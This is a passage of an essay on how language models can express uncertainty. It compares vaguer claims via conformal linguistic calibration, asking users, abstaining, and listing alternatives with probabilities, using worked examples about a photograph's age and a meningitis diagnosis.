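A person who is unsure of a date often gives the decade instead. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) describes a way to automate this. The paper objects to hedges because people differ over what "likely" means, and even "I think there is an 80% chance" may describe the speaker's feeling rather than the facts. Programs that process a model's output also have trouble with hedged statements. A less specific claim avoids these problems because it is either true or false.

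One method samples 100 answers to a question and groups those that mean the same. It starts with the most frequent answer and adds others in order of their similarity to it. If the most frequent answer for the date of Brexit is 2020, the method adds 2019 before 2016, even if 2016 is more common than 2019. At each step, a language model writes a claim that covers all the answers included so far. The method then uses questions with known answers, and a technique related to conformal prediction, to find how vague the claims must be to reach a chosen accuracy.

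On two sets of factual questions, accuracy on new questions stayed within the guaranteed range, near its lower edge, so the claims were not much vaguer than necessary. Jiang and colleagues also report that a small model outperformed GPT-4o on one of the sets, but their adjusted grading did not penalize vagueness. Without the method, the same model often just replaced a name with "someone".

The trained rewriter can fail in a similar way. Given the claim that a man named Miguel Díaz was born on 8 May 1994, it first sensibly reduces the date to the year. When asked for more certainty, it writes that he was born on a day that "is not a typical or common birthdate".

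A vague answer is more useful when it covers one peak than when it has to cover two. For the photograph, "an original, about 40 to 60 years old" is useful and covers a little over half of the probability. Any single claim that also covers the reprint has to be something like "less than 60 years old", which is nearly always true but hides the fact that the photograph could be either an original or a reprint. The system can name both possibilities in only a few more words.

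### Asking and abstaining

Asking the user is best when they have the missing information or can look for it. Someone who asks when *The Office* ended knows which version they watch. The owner of the photograph probably doesn't know whether it is a reprint, but can turn it over and look for a stamp.

The value of asking the user a question is how much the answer is expected to reduce the loss. With the best single answer, 44.2, the expected absolute error for the photograph is 17.8 years. If the system knew which kind of print it was, it would answer 10 or 50 and be off by 3.2 years on average. A question that always settled the matter would save 14.6 years of error. If only one owner in ten could find a stamp, it would save about 1.5. When the user's own question is ambiguous, giving both answers with labels often takes less effort than another exchange, and it is the better choice when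 nobody is there to reply.

Abstention makes sense when no short list of answers would hold much probability. For example, a system with no information about a stranger's birthday would have less than a 1% chance of including it in a list of three dates. Jiang and colleagues treat abstention as the vaguest possible claim, one compatible with every state of the world. Band and colleagues object that it withholds the plausible answers and their probabilities. That objection is right for the photograph, because a system that needs to be 75% sure before answering would say "I don't know" even though its posterior makes it almost certain that the print is close to 10 or between about 40 and 60 years old.

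Models are also not good at choosing when to abstain. Damani and colleagues cite AbstentionBench, a 2025 test on which language models did poorly and reasoning training often made them worse.

### The case for one answer anyway

Longer reports have drawbacks. In Kirchhof and colleagues' tests, a summary of 20 samples was about twice as long as a greedy answer and took nearly three times as long to produce. If most questions have one clear answer, most of that extra text and time is wasted, and users learn to skip the alternatives when a model lists them routinely.

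Some readers will take the first item and ignore the rest, including the probabilities. For them, only the accuracy of the first answer matters, and giving a list made that answer less accurate on Puri and colleagues' diagnosis task. Band and colleagues' experiment doesn't show how common such readers are, because its participants had a forecasting task and were told to use the text.

Reporting inaccurate probabilities can also do more harm than reporting none. MIT's *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”*, an article about Damani and colleagues' work, notes that a model that reports 95% confidence but is right half the time gives the user no reason to seek a second opinion. The remaining errors in these experiments, 21 and 44 percentage points, are large enough for this to matter, though the models were far smaller than the leading ones.

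The system can report a single value and still list the alternatives. This answers the strongest practical objection to reporting more than one answer, which is that many decisions need a single value. The catalogue form has one box, and a program that sorts photographs by age can't sort by "10 or 50". The system can put "50" in the box and write "original; 40% chance of a reprint about 10 years old" in the notes. That note preserves nearly the whole posterior, so an insurer can recover the mean of 34 from it, and a dealer can apply their own costs.

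A list also has to include the possibilities that matter, even when they are not the most probable. Suppose the chances for a patient with suspected meningitis are 70% for a viral infection, 12% for each of two harmless conditions and 6% for a bacterial infection. With the losses used earlier, the doctor should give antibiotics whenever the bacterial probability is above about 4.8%. A list of the three most probable diagnoses would omit the bacterial infection, as would the smallest set with 90% coverage, so a doctor who relied on either would withhold the antibiotics.
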